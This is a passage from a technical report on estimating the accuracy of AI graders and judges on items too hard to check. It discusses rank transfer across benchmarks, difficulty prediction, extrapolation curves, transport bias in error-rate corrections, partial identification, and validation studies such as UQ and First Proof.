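| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (joint 4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
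| GPT-4o | 0.45 (joint 8th) | 0.31 (18th) | 0.75 (18th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |

Llama's rank changed by 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 graders moved at least four places between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues conclude that a grader's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on others.

Their published kappa values suggest a narrower conclusion, that a grader's rank may carry over fairly well between sets that both test correctness and both separate good graders from bad ones. The rank correlation is about 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.51 between MT-Bench and either of the others. On MT-Bench, all 21 graders have kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a grader several places in the ranking. MT-Bench also measures which answer people prefer rather than which one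 is correct.

In every case, a grader's accuracy on one benchmark is a poor estimate of its accuracy on another. Llama agreed with the answer key on 89% of RewardBench pairs but only 66% of JudgeBench pairs, and guessing would give about 50% on either.

Li, Liu and colleagues broke accuracy down further, for seven graders on six benchmarks. One of their measures, position robustness, is the share of pairs that a grader gets right whichever answer comes first. Rankings on this measure had an average correlation of 0.87 between benchmarks. The seven graders ranked in exactly the same order on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, a version with added material meant to mislead graders, but their scores on JudgeBench-Pro were 31 points lower on average. Knowing the ranking would not have been enough to predict that drop.

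Rankings by the kind of error carried over only partly. To get harder pairs without selecting them by the graders' own mistakes, the group had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both answers in 139 pairs. Three of the seven graders show how different the results were:

| Grader | All pairs | Invented facts | Omitted qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 56% | 57% |
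| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 27% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best grader overall but did worse than GPT-4o-mini on omissions. The omission figures are rough because they come from only 30 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's 52% is close to chance. Still, the results suggest that different kinds of error are hard for different graders. A single difficulty scale would rank an omission and an invented fact in the same order for every grader, but the order differed among these graders.

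### Predicting difficulty from an item's features

Testing programmes normally measure an item's difficulty by trying it out on pupils, which is slow and expensive. Researchers have long tried to predict it from the item itself. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, a Rasch model in which difficulty is a weighted sum of features:

difficulty = constant + weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

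In a calculus test, for example, each feature might be the number of times a problem requires a particular rule. Testers choose the features, estimate the weights from marked answers, and can then calculate the difficulty of a new item before anyone has tried it. This method would suit the proposal for graders if the features explain the difficulty and the weights stay the same for harder items.

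Small errors in the weights used to predict difficulty become large errors for items far beyond the keyed set. Suppose each step in a proof adds 0.02 to its judging difficulty and each result cited without proof adds 0.3. A proof with 50 steps and two cited results has a difficulty of 1.6, and one with 200 steps and five cited results has a difficulty of 5.5. If the true weight for a step is 0.015, the first estimate is too high by 0.25 and the second by 1. Under the Rasch model, an error of 1 can lower predicted accuracy to 50% when the true figure is 73%.

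To predict how hard a wrong answer is to judge, it is most useful to know what kind of mistake it contains. Without an answer key, the testers don't know this, or even whether there is a mistake. At most, they can predict how hard the answer would be to accept if it were correct and how hard it would be to reject if it were wrong.

Attempts to predict how hard a question is to solve from its text have had moderate success. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tried several methods on 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test, each classed as easy, medium or hard based on students' results. They kept 217 of the questions for the final comparison and scored the methods by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

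| Method | Weighted kappa | Questions placed at the right level |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using counts of language features | 0.55 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a rating | 0.58 | 62% |
| ConvBERT, a small language model trained on labelled questions | 0.63 | 60% |

Picking a level at random would be right a third of the time. With 217 questions, the differences between the methods could easily be due to chance.

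Better features may help more than better text processing. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yi and others that used eight features of mathematics questions, including the number of reasoning steps and the complexity of the calculations, to place 81% of the questions at the right level. They also cite Zotos and others, who predicted the share of students who would get each reading question right and were typically off by about 17 percentage points.

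These studies test their predictions on questions of the same kind as the ones they learned from. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, also tested predictions across 11 different types of task. They used a version of IRT with several abilities, in which a small neural network turns a question's text into a list of features:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model's baseline + sum of ability × matching feature)))

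For each AI model, they then measured how often the predictions ranked a question that the model got right above one that it got wrong. Random ranking would score 0.5. The predictions scored well above that on new questions from the same type of task, but much closer to 0.5 on questions from another type. These scores are the 90th percentile across models, so most models' scores were lower. Predictions of which models would do better on a given question carried over to other tasks more successfully, which fits the results for graders' ranks.

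An unsolved research problem may differ from the items with answer keys as much as these task types differ from each other. If so, testers would learn very little from a difficulty predicted from the problem's text.

### Asking AI models how hard an item is

It would be simpler to ask a capable AI model to rate a question's difficulty. Three recent studies compared such ratings with difficulty measured on real students. In the first, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 21 AI models with access to the correct answers rated questions from medical, English and college admissions exams. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the measured difficulty, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for mathematics. Newer models weren't reliably better, with GPT-5 averaging 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 averaging 0.44.

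*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's ENEM exam on a scale from 1 to 10. It compared the ratings with the exam's official IRT difficulties, converted to the same scale. With each model's best prompt, the highest correlation was 0.37, and the typical error ranged from 1.40 to 2.25 points. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error, 1.19 points.

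Much of this error came from consistently rating questions as too easy. OpenAI's o3 gave ratings that were about 3 points too low on average, or 2 units on the exam's IRT scale. Testers who have some items of known difficulty can correct this shift by adding a constant, but that doesn't improve the order of the items. With a correlation of 0.37, even perfectly rescaled ratings would reduce the typical error by only about 7% compared with using the average difficulty for every item.

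The ratings are least accurate for hard questions, which matter most here. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 with its default settings rated 57% of the hard questions easy and the rest medium. GPT-5.4 rated only 5% of them hard. Both models could probably answer most of these questions easily, which would make it harder for them to predict what students struggle with. Telling GPT-5 to play the role of a weak student improved its ratings considerably.

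AI models misjudge what students find hard, but this may not matter much for AI graders. The scale has to measure what is hard for the graders themselves, which can be quite different. Li, Chen and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the 21 models' own answers, and the resulting difficulties correlated only 0.13 to 0.39 with the students'. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, more than 90% of the models got 70% right. Cong and colleagues found a similarly weak match between the news summaries that people find hard to rate and those that AI models find hard to rate.

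A model's difficulty ratings could still be useful if they were higher for the questions it got wrong. Given one question it answered wrongly and one it answered correctly, a model whose ratings were unrelated to its errors would rate the first as harder half of the time. The 21 models did so 56% of the time on average, and GPT-5 67% of the time. The researchers take this as a lack of self-knowledge, but the prompts asked how hard the questions would be for students. A model might do better if asked directly how likely it is to be wrong. None of these three studies collected ratings of how hard an answer is to judge.

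### Estimating difficulty without an answer key

Difficulty estimates based on success rates need an answer key, as explained earlier. Without one, testers know only how many graders accepted an answer.

Suppose 60% of a large group of graders with average ability 0 accept a proof. If the proof is valid, 60% of them were right, and its difficulty is about −0.4 in a Rasch model with little spread in ability. If the proof is invalid, only 40% were right, and its difficulty is about +0.4. If 90% accept the proof, the two possible difficulties are about −2.2 and +2.2. Stronger agreement therefore makes the difficulty more uncertain, because the proof is either very easy or very hard to judge and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

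Researchers have tried several substitutes that need no key. Zhou and colleagues used the variety of answers that a model gives when it tries the same question repeatedly. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer each question eight times and calculated

difficulty = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over the different answers) / log(number of attempts)

where *p* is the share of attempts that gave each answer. If all eight attempts agree, the difficulty is 0. If they split evenly between two answers it is 0.33, and if all eight differ it is 1. When the researchers replaced their original measure of difficulty with this one, they got the same main results, including the fall in sensitivity on harder questions.

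This measure assumes that a model gives varied answers when it is likely to be wrong. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the question will look as easy as possible. The measure also needs short answers that a program can compare, which makes it hard to use for proofs, since two valid proofs of a theorem may have no line in common. It measures how hard a question is to solve, so it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

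Testers could apply the same idea to judging by asking one grader to judge the same answer several times. A grader that accepts it four times out of eight is clearly unsure, but one that accepts it every time may have missed the same gap every time. Zotos and others used signs of uncertainty more cautiously, combining them with features of the question's text. The signs were the probability that AI models gave to their first choice and the effect of changing the order of the options. The combination predicted students' results better than the text features alone. The researchers learned how much weight to give each sign from students' marked answers, so the method needs an answer key for the original questions but not for new ones.

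### Human labels and learning across levels

Difficulty labels such as school grade or an expert's rating don't require marked answers from AI models, so testers might hope to use them for research problems too. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, checked how well these labels match how hard questions are for AI models. They estimated each question's difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. The accuracy of newer Qwen3 models, which hadn't contributed to the estimates, fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest.

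Most human labels were only weakly related to these difficulties. For science questions, school grade, experts' ratings and the type of thinking required all correlated weakly and positively with difficulty. The strongest correlation for any label was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. In a set of harder general knowledge questions, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in school mathematics and −0.08 in competition mathematics, so a weight for reasoning steps estimated on one of these sets, as in Fischer's model, would be badly wrong on the other.

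Kordi and colleagues also tested whether training models on questions of one difficulty improves their accuracy on questions of another. They divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, then trained each of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group and tested it on the other nine. The models improved less on groups further in difficulty from the one they had trained on. When the gap was large, some models did worse than before training. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, for example, training on the hardest questions reduced accuracy on easy ones.

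These models were learning to answer questions, and it isn't clear that graders learn the same way. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and others in which reward models, AI models trained to score answers, could generalize from easy problems to hard ones even when models trained to produce answers did not. That is encouraging for graders, but Sun and others sorted problems by human labels of difficulty. Some of the "hard" problems may have been no harder for the models than the easy ones by the measure Kordi and colleagues use.

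## What gradable items can say about accuracy beyond them

Even if testers knew exactly how much harder the unmarked answers were to judge than the keyed ones, they would still have to predict a grader's accuracy on the hard answers from its results on the easier ones. Several very different predictions can fit the same results.

### Three curves through the same points

Imagine a grader that is right on 97.6% of keyed items at difficulty −1, 94.0% at difficulty 0 and 86.6% at difficulty 1. There is no answer key for anything harder. If *b* is the difficulty and L(*x*) is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), then all three of these curves fit the results to within about 0.6 percentage points:

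- 50% floor: accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × L(2 − *b*)
- No floor: accuracy = L(2.775 − 0.922*b*)
- 80% floor: accuracy = 0.8 + 0.2 × L(0.71 − 1.35*b*)

| Difficulty | 50% floor | No floor | 80% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (keyed) | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| 0 (keyed) | 94.0% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| 1 (keyed) | 86.6% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 75% | 72% | 82% |
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 81% |
| 4 | 56% | 29% | 80% |

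A grader with a 50% floor guesses when an item is too hard for it. A grader with no floor is misled more reliably as items get harder, accepting wrong answers because the errors are plausible or rejecting correct ones because the arguments are unfamiliar. Cong and colleagues used a curve with no floor in their study of short-answer grading, where some graders did worse than chance on the hardest responses.

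An 80% floor could come from a partial check that works at any difficulty. For example, a grader might test a claimed formula on small cases by computer. If this settles 60% of the items and the grader guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time. But a grader that rejects everything also scores 80% if 80% of the answers are wrong. So even if testers knew the third curve was correct, they would still need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

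More keyed items at the same three difficulties would help very little. Testers would need about 30,000 keyed items to have an 80% chance of telling the 80% floor from the 50% floor, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and about 700,000 to tell the 50% floor from no floor. At difficulty 2, about 250 items would be enough for the first comparison and 1,400 for the second. At difficulty 4, about 30 would be enough for either.

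School scales have a similar weakness, since Bolt and colleagues found that a seemingly negligible misfit in the curve can distort them. A real example from AI evaluation concerns solving tasks rather than grading answers. METR, a research non-profit, estimates each AI model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It fits a logistic curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

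METR (2026) tried a range of other reasonable curves. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most other models' estimates changed less. Several of the curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well, so the data gave little reason to prefer one of them.

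Results on easy tasks also affected the estimate for hard ones. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so a few such failures make the curve shallower, which raises predicted success on long tasks. A grader's careless mistakes on easy items could inflate its predicted accuracy on hard ones in the same way. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR (2026) wrote in an earlier note that there weren't enough tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

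### Correcting with the wrong error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction, described earlier, uses a grader's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the share of correct answers in a batch from the share the grader accepts. Applying error rates measured on one set of items to another is called transport. Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 on the keyed items, but 0.7 and 0.6 on a batch of harder answers. If 20% of the harder answers are correct, the grader accepts 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46% of them. The correction with the rates from the keyed items gives (0.46 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 45%, more than twice the true share.

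Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact size of this error for large samples:

bias = [share correct × (true sensitivity − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − share correct) × (assumed specificity − true specificity)] / (assumed sensitivity + assumed specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.2 × −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.25. The loss of sensitivity lowers the estimate and the loss of specificity raises it. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.9, the estimate would have been 50%, so the worse grader gives an estimate closer to the truth. The two errors can also cancel. With a true sensitivity of 0.7 and a true specificity of 0.85, the corrected estimate would be exactly 20%. An accurate estimate on one batch is therefore weak evidence that the error rates will hold for the next.

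The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 0 for a grader that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* divides by the square of this index, so the correction becomes unstable as the grader gets worse. Even if testers knew the true rates of 0.7 and 0.6, the index would be only 0.3, and a chance error of 3 percentage points in the accepted share would change the estimate by 10 points.

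Correcting for the judge's errors still works when the keyed items differ from the rest only in their share of correct answers. In a simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, that share varies from 25% to 75% among the keyed items and stays at 50% in the new batch, while the judge's sensitivity is always 0.9 and its specificity 0.7. The simulation doesn't cover harder items that change the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when testers reuse error rates across answers from different AI models, and finds that even moderate differences in the rates can seriously distort the results, especially comparisons between models.

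Some evidence suggests that real differences can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of recordings of AI agents using websites. Experts marked each recording as a success or failure. For three AI judges, sensitivity was between 84% and 88% on the shortest third of the recordings and between 18% and 48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer recordings can differ in other ways, but a tester who used the sensitivity measured on short recordings for long ones would have greatly overestimated how sensitive the judges were on the long ones.

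Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether a judge's error rates on one coding agent carry over to another. The study used 20 pairs of older and newer agents and 250 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where automated tests show whether a fix works. Three AI judges decided whether each fix was correct. Li measured each judge's error rates on the older agent's fixes and used them to correct the newer agent's estimated success rate. This correction made the comparison between the two agents less accurate in 59 of 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

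The judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents, which caused much of the problem. On the same problems, they accepted failures from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failures from the weaker half. Youden's index was also low, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied these differences. Random error alone doesn't explain the result. In simulations where a judge's errors didn't depend on the agent, transport multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with a factor of 5.2 in the real data. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, with its average error rising from 3.5 to 5.2 points, though it gave verdicts on only part of the sample.

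Asking the same grader several times doesn't solve this. Ameur and colleagues point out that a majority vote makes a grader more accurate on items where it is usually right and less accurate on items where it is usually wrong. If a grader has a 29% chance of being right on each hard item, the majority of three independent attempts will be right 20% of the time.

### Where the keyed items run out

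Testers can avoid transport error by measuring the grader's error rates separately for each kind of item and applying each correction only to items of that kind. This requires keyed examples of both correct and wrong answers for each kind. The support is the range of items for which such examples exist.

Where no answers can be checked, a grader's verdicts alone can't show what share of the answers is correct. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of some very hard answers. It may be accepting 60% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts would then carry no information, and the share of correct answers could be anything from 0% to 100%. More verdicts from the same grader can't rule this out.

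If only part of a batch lies outside the support, testers can still get a range for the success rate, as wide as the share of items outside. Ameur and colleagues give an example with four groups of agent recordings. Keyed examples cover 80% of the recordings, and after correcting the verdicts on those, successes among them make up 44.5% of the whole batch. The other 20% could be all failures or all successes, so the overall success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Extrapolating from short recordings gives 43.1%, which is below the lowest rate consistent with the verdicts and keyed examples.

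For a batch in which every answer is too hard to check, the range is 0% to 100%. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data limit the true value to a range but don't favor any value within it. Testers can narrow the range only by using other knowledge. In the example, if they had good reason to believe that between 20% and 60% of the uncovered recordings were successes, the overall range would shrink to between 48.5% and 56.5%.

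The support can also be smaller than it looks. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted recordings into 48 types by length, task and use of tools, and required at least five keyed successes and five keyed failures of each type. The types that met this standard covered only 21% of the batch with 600 keyed recordings, and 80% with 4,800. Proofs differ in many more than three ways, so a few hundred keyed proofs might leave large gaps even at moderate difficulty.

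Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what testers can learn if they know only minimum values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. In that case,

(accepted share + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ share correct ≤ accepted share / minimum sensitivity

with limits of 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 46% of the answers. If the testers knew that its sensitivity was at least 0.7 and its specificity at least 0.6, they could conclude that between 10% and 66% of the answers were correct. The true share of 20% lies in this range, which is wide but more useful than the single wrong estimate of 45%.

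Chen and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption, that a grader accepts correct answers at least as often as wrong ones, leaves the range at 0% to 100%, because the grader could still accept both equally often. Testers therefore need actual minimum values, which they normally get from keyed items like the ones they want to judge. For answers that nobody can check, they have to extrapolate these values from items that can be checked.

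### Reasons for extrapolating anyway

The range of 0% to 100% rests on the assumption that a grader's behaviour on easy items is no evidence of its behaviour on hard ones, which is too pessimistic. Most abilities change gradually, so a grader that is 94% accurate at one difficulty is unlikely to be 10% accurate at a slightly higher one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes a similar case for AI models that solve problems. In one of its examples, a model's average score falls from 62% to 40% when the mix of questions changes, but its estimated ability stays at 4.3 because its accuracy at each difficulty level hasn't changed. On this view, an ability curve should predict results on new kinds of test better than an average score does. However, for levels above its current range, the paper says only that today's models would probably get low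 scores.

A smooth trend also depends on the kind of item. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how often AI models solve a type of task and how accurately they verify its answers. This suggests that testers could predict verification accuracy on a new type of task from how hard it is to solve. But the tasks formed two groups with different trends. School mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles were easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve, than tests of scientific or general knowledge, so a line fitted to one group would give wrong predictions for the other.

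Even within one kind of task, the trend may not continue at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose much faster for longer tasks. Someone with only the 2-to-30-minute tasks would have concluded that longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems.

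Testers can limit the error by extrapolating only a short distance. The three curves in the first example differ by about 10 points at difficulty 2, 30 points at difficulty 3 and 51 points at difficulty 4. Between difficulties 0 and 1, accuracy fell by about 7.5 points. If testers assume that it falls no more than twice as fast beyond the keyed items, accuracy at difficulty 2 should be at least 72%, which holds for all three curves. Extending the same assumption to difficulty 4 gives a minimum of 42%, but the curve with no floor drops to 29% there because it falls faster as difficulty increases.

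Short steps are most useful when testers can check each one before taking the next. If experts can mark some items at difficulty 2, the testers can refit the curve and make a new prediction for difficulty 3. Without those marks, extrapolating in three short steps is no safer than extrapolating in one long step.

A theory of how the grader works could justify extrapolating further from gradable items. The grader in the earlier example wrongly objects to one valid step in every thousand. If that rate is the same for every proof, its sensitivity is 90% for proofs with 100 steps, 82% for 200 steps and 14% for 2,000 steps. Testers could then measure the error rate on short proofs and calculate the sensitivity for long ones.

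Now suppose that the grader never objects to valid steps in half of the proofs, and objects to two in a thousand in the other half. Its average error rate is unchanged. Its sensitivity is 91% for 100 steps and 84% for 200, almost the same as before. For 2,000 steps, however, it is 51% instead of 14%, because the grader still passes long proofs of the easier kind.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves a general version of this problem for the curves that METR uses. When the curve is shallow enough, the same results could come from a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during a task, depending on how the tasks differ. Repeated attempts at the same tasks add information by showing how much the chance of success varies between tasks of equal length. Testers could similarly measure how often a grader accepts the same valid proof twice. In the example with 100-step proofs,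 this would happen 82% of the time if all proofs had the same error rate and 84% if there were two kinds with different error rates.

The most cautious assumption is monotonicity, which means that a grader's sensitivity and specificity never rise as items get harder. The rates at the hardest level with an answer key are then upper limits for all harder levels. In the three-curve example, accuracy at difficulty 4 could be no higher than 86.6%. If testers also assume that the grader never does worse than chance, accuracy must be at least 50%, but this assumption rules out the curve with no floor without evidence against it.

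Upper limits on sensitivity and specificity can be enough to reject a grader. If both are at most 0.9 and no more than 20% of the hard answers are correct, then at most 69% of the accepted answers are correct, so a user who needs 95% can reject the grader. But upper limits can't show that a grader is good enough, and on their own they usually do little to narrow down what share of the answers is correct. If the grader accepts 46% of the hard answers, it could be accepting 46% of the correct ones and 46% of the wrong ones, whatever share is correct. Its sensitivity would then be 0.46 and its specificity 0.54, both within the limits.

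The evidence for monotonicity is stronger for sensitivity than for specificity, at least when difficulty means how hard a question is to solve. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis question by question, sensitivity was again lower on harder questions, and it varied more between questions. Specificity again had no consistent trend.

Li found that the specificity of AI judges rose with difficulty on web tasks but fell with difficulty on coding problems. On web tasks, the judges accepted about 12% of failed attempts when no other agent had solved the task, and 23% to 26% when at least one had. Li therefore predicted the same trend for the coding problems, but there the judges accepted failed fixes 38 to 48 percentage points more often on problems that no other agent had solved than on problems that every other agent had. Adjusting for the agent and the source of the task weakened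 both trends. A tester who assumed that the coding problems followed the web trend would have treated specificity on the easier problems as a lower limit for the harder ones, when it was an upper limit.

### Hiding the keys to the hardest items

To check an extrapolation method, testers can take a set of items with known correct verdicts, including some very hard ones, and hide the verdicts for the hardest fifth. They fit a curve to the grader's results on the remaining items, record the sensitivity and specificity it predicts for the hidden fifth, and then compare those predictions with the grader's actual results. A useful method should at least predict better than assuming that accuracy stays the same as on the hardest of the remaining items.

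The difficulty measure must not use the hidden verdicts, since testers wouldn't have them for unmarked answers. This rules out ordinary IRT difficulties calculated from the whole key. Choosing the hardest items by the grader's own mistakes would also spoil the test, because the grader would do badly on them by definition. To measure a rate of around 50% to within 5 points, testers would need hidden items with about 400 correct answers for sensitivity and 400 wrong ones for specificity.

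The hidden range of difficulty should also be about as wide as the range over which the testers want to extrapolate. Suppose the true curve in the first example is the one with the 50% floor, and testers hide the results at difficulty 1. If the three types of curve are fitted to the other two points, they predict accuracies of 86.6%, 85.8% and 88.5% at difficulty 1. With a few hundred hidden items, all three would usually pass, even though their predictions at difficulty 4 would differ enormously.

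No published study seems to have run this test on graders, by predicting a grader's error rates on the hardest items from easier ones and then checking the predictions against a withheld answer key. Several studies come close. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), by Sun and others, mentioned earlier, trained graders on easy mathematics problems and used them to evaluate answers to hard ones. It measured how useful the graders were afterwards, but didn't predict their accuracy in advance.

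*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) ran a similar test on models that answer questions. Training on easy data gave 70% to 100% of the improvement from training on hard data, although the benefit seemed to shrink when the difficulty gap was large enough. The study could use only questions that people had already labelled reliably. Any hidden-key test has the same limit, because someone must have been able to mark the hidden items.

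The closest results come from filters that use an AI model's apparent confidence to decide which of its answers are safe to use. Like a grader, such a filter accepts some answers and rejects others, and its designers use keyed items to choose a threshold that should keep errors below a target. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a standard method for choosing a single threshold for a mixture of multiple-choice questions. When the mixture changed slightly between the keyed questions and the new ones, errors exceeded the target in up to 47% of trials.

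*Pause and Reflect* (2026) set thresholds on an easier dataset and tested them on a harder one. For two of the three models it describes, the error rate was several times the target. The third model was about equally accurate on both datasets, and its error rate stayed close to the target. Resetting the threshold with just 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought error rates back in line with the target in every case, although fewer answers then passed the threshold.

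## Finding hard items whose answers are known or become known

In the study of confidence filters, 25 labelled questions from a harder dataset were enough to fix a threshold that had failed on that dataset. Testers who can't trust an extrapolation can likewise look for items with known answers that more closely resemble the ones they can't mark. They can borrow similar questions, plant errors in correct answers, wait for answers to become known, or pay experts to mark a sample. With each method, the items with known answers still differ somewhat from the target items, and that difference may change a grader's error rates.

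### Similar questions with known answers

Nie and colleagues collected similar questions for UQ, their study of unsolved questions, starting with about 3 million unanswered ones from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. AI models then screened out questions that looked vague or easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

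Nobody had an answer key for these questions, so Nie and colleagues tested their AI validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, written by experts in many subjects. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of them correctly but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers. Nie and colleagues take this gap as a reason to think that AI models can validate answers to questions they can't solve.

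The two figures aren't directly comparable, though. In the group's main test, only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a validator that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time, and none of the validators tested did better than that.

| Validator | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple prompt | 22% | 91% | 11% | 13% |
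| o3, one simple prompt | 58% | 78% | 55% | 21% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 82% | 34% | 89% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three-stage pipeline | 85% | 25% | 94% | 40% |
| Reject everything | 87% | 0% | 100% | – |

In the pipeline, a model first infers which question the answer would fit and compares it with the real question. It then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. An answer has to pass every stage. The pipeline raised precision to 40% at best, but the validator then rejected three-quarters of the correct answers.

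To see whether these results carry over, the group tried the validators on 30 more Stack Exchange questions that met the same criteria but had known answers. The pattern of accuracy was much the same. But with 30 questions, a validator that scores 65% could have a true accuracy from about 48% to 82%. If 13% of the answers are correct, each answering model also supplies only about four correct ones for measuring sensitivity. An important difference from the 500 questions is that someone had managed to answer these 30.

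In another check, human reviewers agreed with the validator on 98 of 100 answers to unsolved questions. They agreed with all 97 of its rejections but upheld only one of the three answers it accepted.

The group then ran the validator on answers from eight AI models to all 500 unsolved questions. For 144 questions, at least one answer passed. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of those 144 and upheld 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. Humanity's Last Exam probably did little to reveal this problem, since models have less reason to cite anything when a question has a short known answer.

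### How much a lower base rate explains

Precision was 31% or 40% on the exam questions, depending on the version of the pipeline, and 11% on the unsolved ones. As with Aletheia, a lower base rate could explain the drop as well as a worse validator could. Its effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds that any answer is correct × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

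The last factor is about 3.0 for the o3 pipeline and 4.5 for the two-model version. If it stayed the same, a fall in the base rate from 13% to about 4% (for o3) or 3% (for the two models) would lower precision to 11%. Base rates that low are quite plausible for questions that nobody had managed to answer in at least two years, so a lower base rate could explain the whole drop.

The share of answers that the validator accepted gives a partial check on this. If error rates were unchanged, the o3 pipeline would accept at least 11% of any batch, because it accepts 11% of wrong answers, and the two-model version would accept at least 5.5%. On the unsolved questions, the validator accepted 5% of the answers from the four models that had also taken part in the exam test. This fits the two-model version fairly well. If the o3 pipeline produced these results, it must have rejected wrong answers more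 often than before, and its sensitivity may have changed too.

The figure of 11% is also uncertain. Nie and colleagues note that reviewers find it easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so the answers to the 53 questions they left unchecked are probably correct more often than the ones they checked. Precision would be 7% if all 53 were wrong and 44% if all 53 were right, in which case it would not have dropped.

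A set of substitute questions also goes out of date. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release. As models learn to answer its questions, the exam becomes a worse substitute for questions nobody can answer.

### Solved problems that nobody has published

Mathematicians often have research problems that they have solved but not yet published. These resemble open problems more closely than exam questions do. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten such problems and kept the answers encrypted for a short time, so that no AI model could have trained on them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) followed with ten more, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked.

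A known proof of a theorem doesn't show whether a different proof is valid. In the second round, one AI system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. They could not have checked its proof by comparing it with the human one, which is why the project needed so many expert referees.

The referees also had to agree on what counts as correct. They put each proof in one of four categories, and a proof passed if it was rated "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions". When a referee was unsure whether an error was minor or major, the organisers asked whether a specialist could be trusted to fix it without another review. A stricter rule would change the label of some proofs in the answer key from correct to incorrect, which would change every grader's measured sensitivity and specificity.

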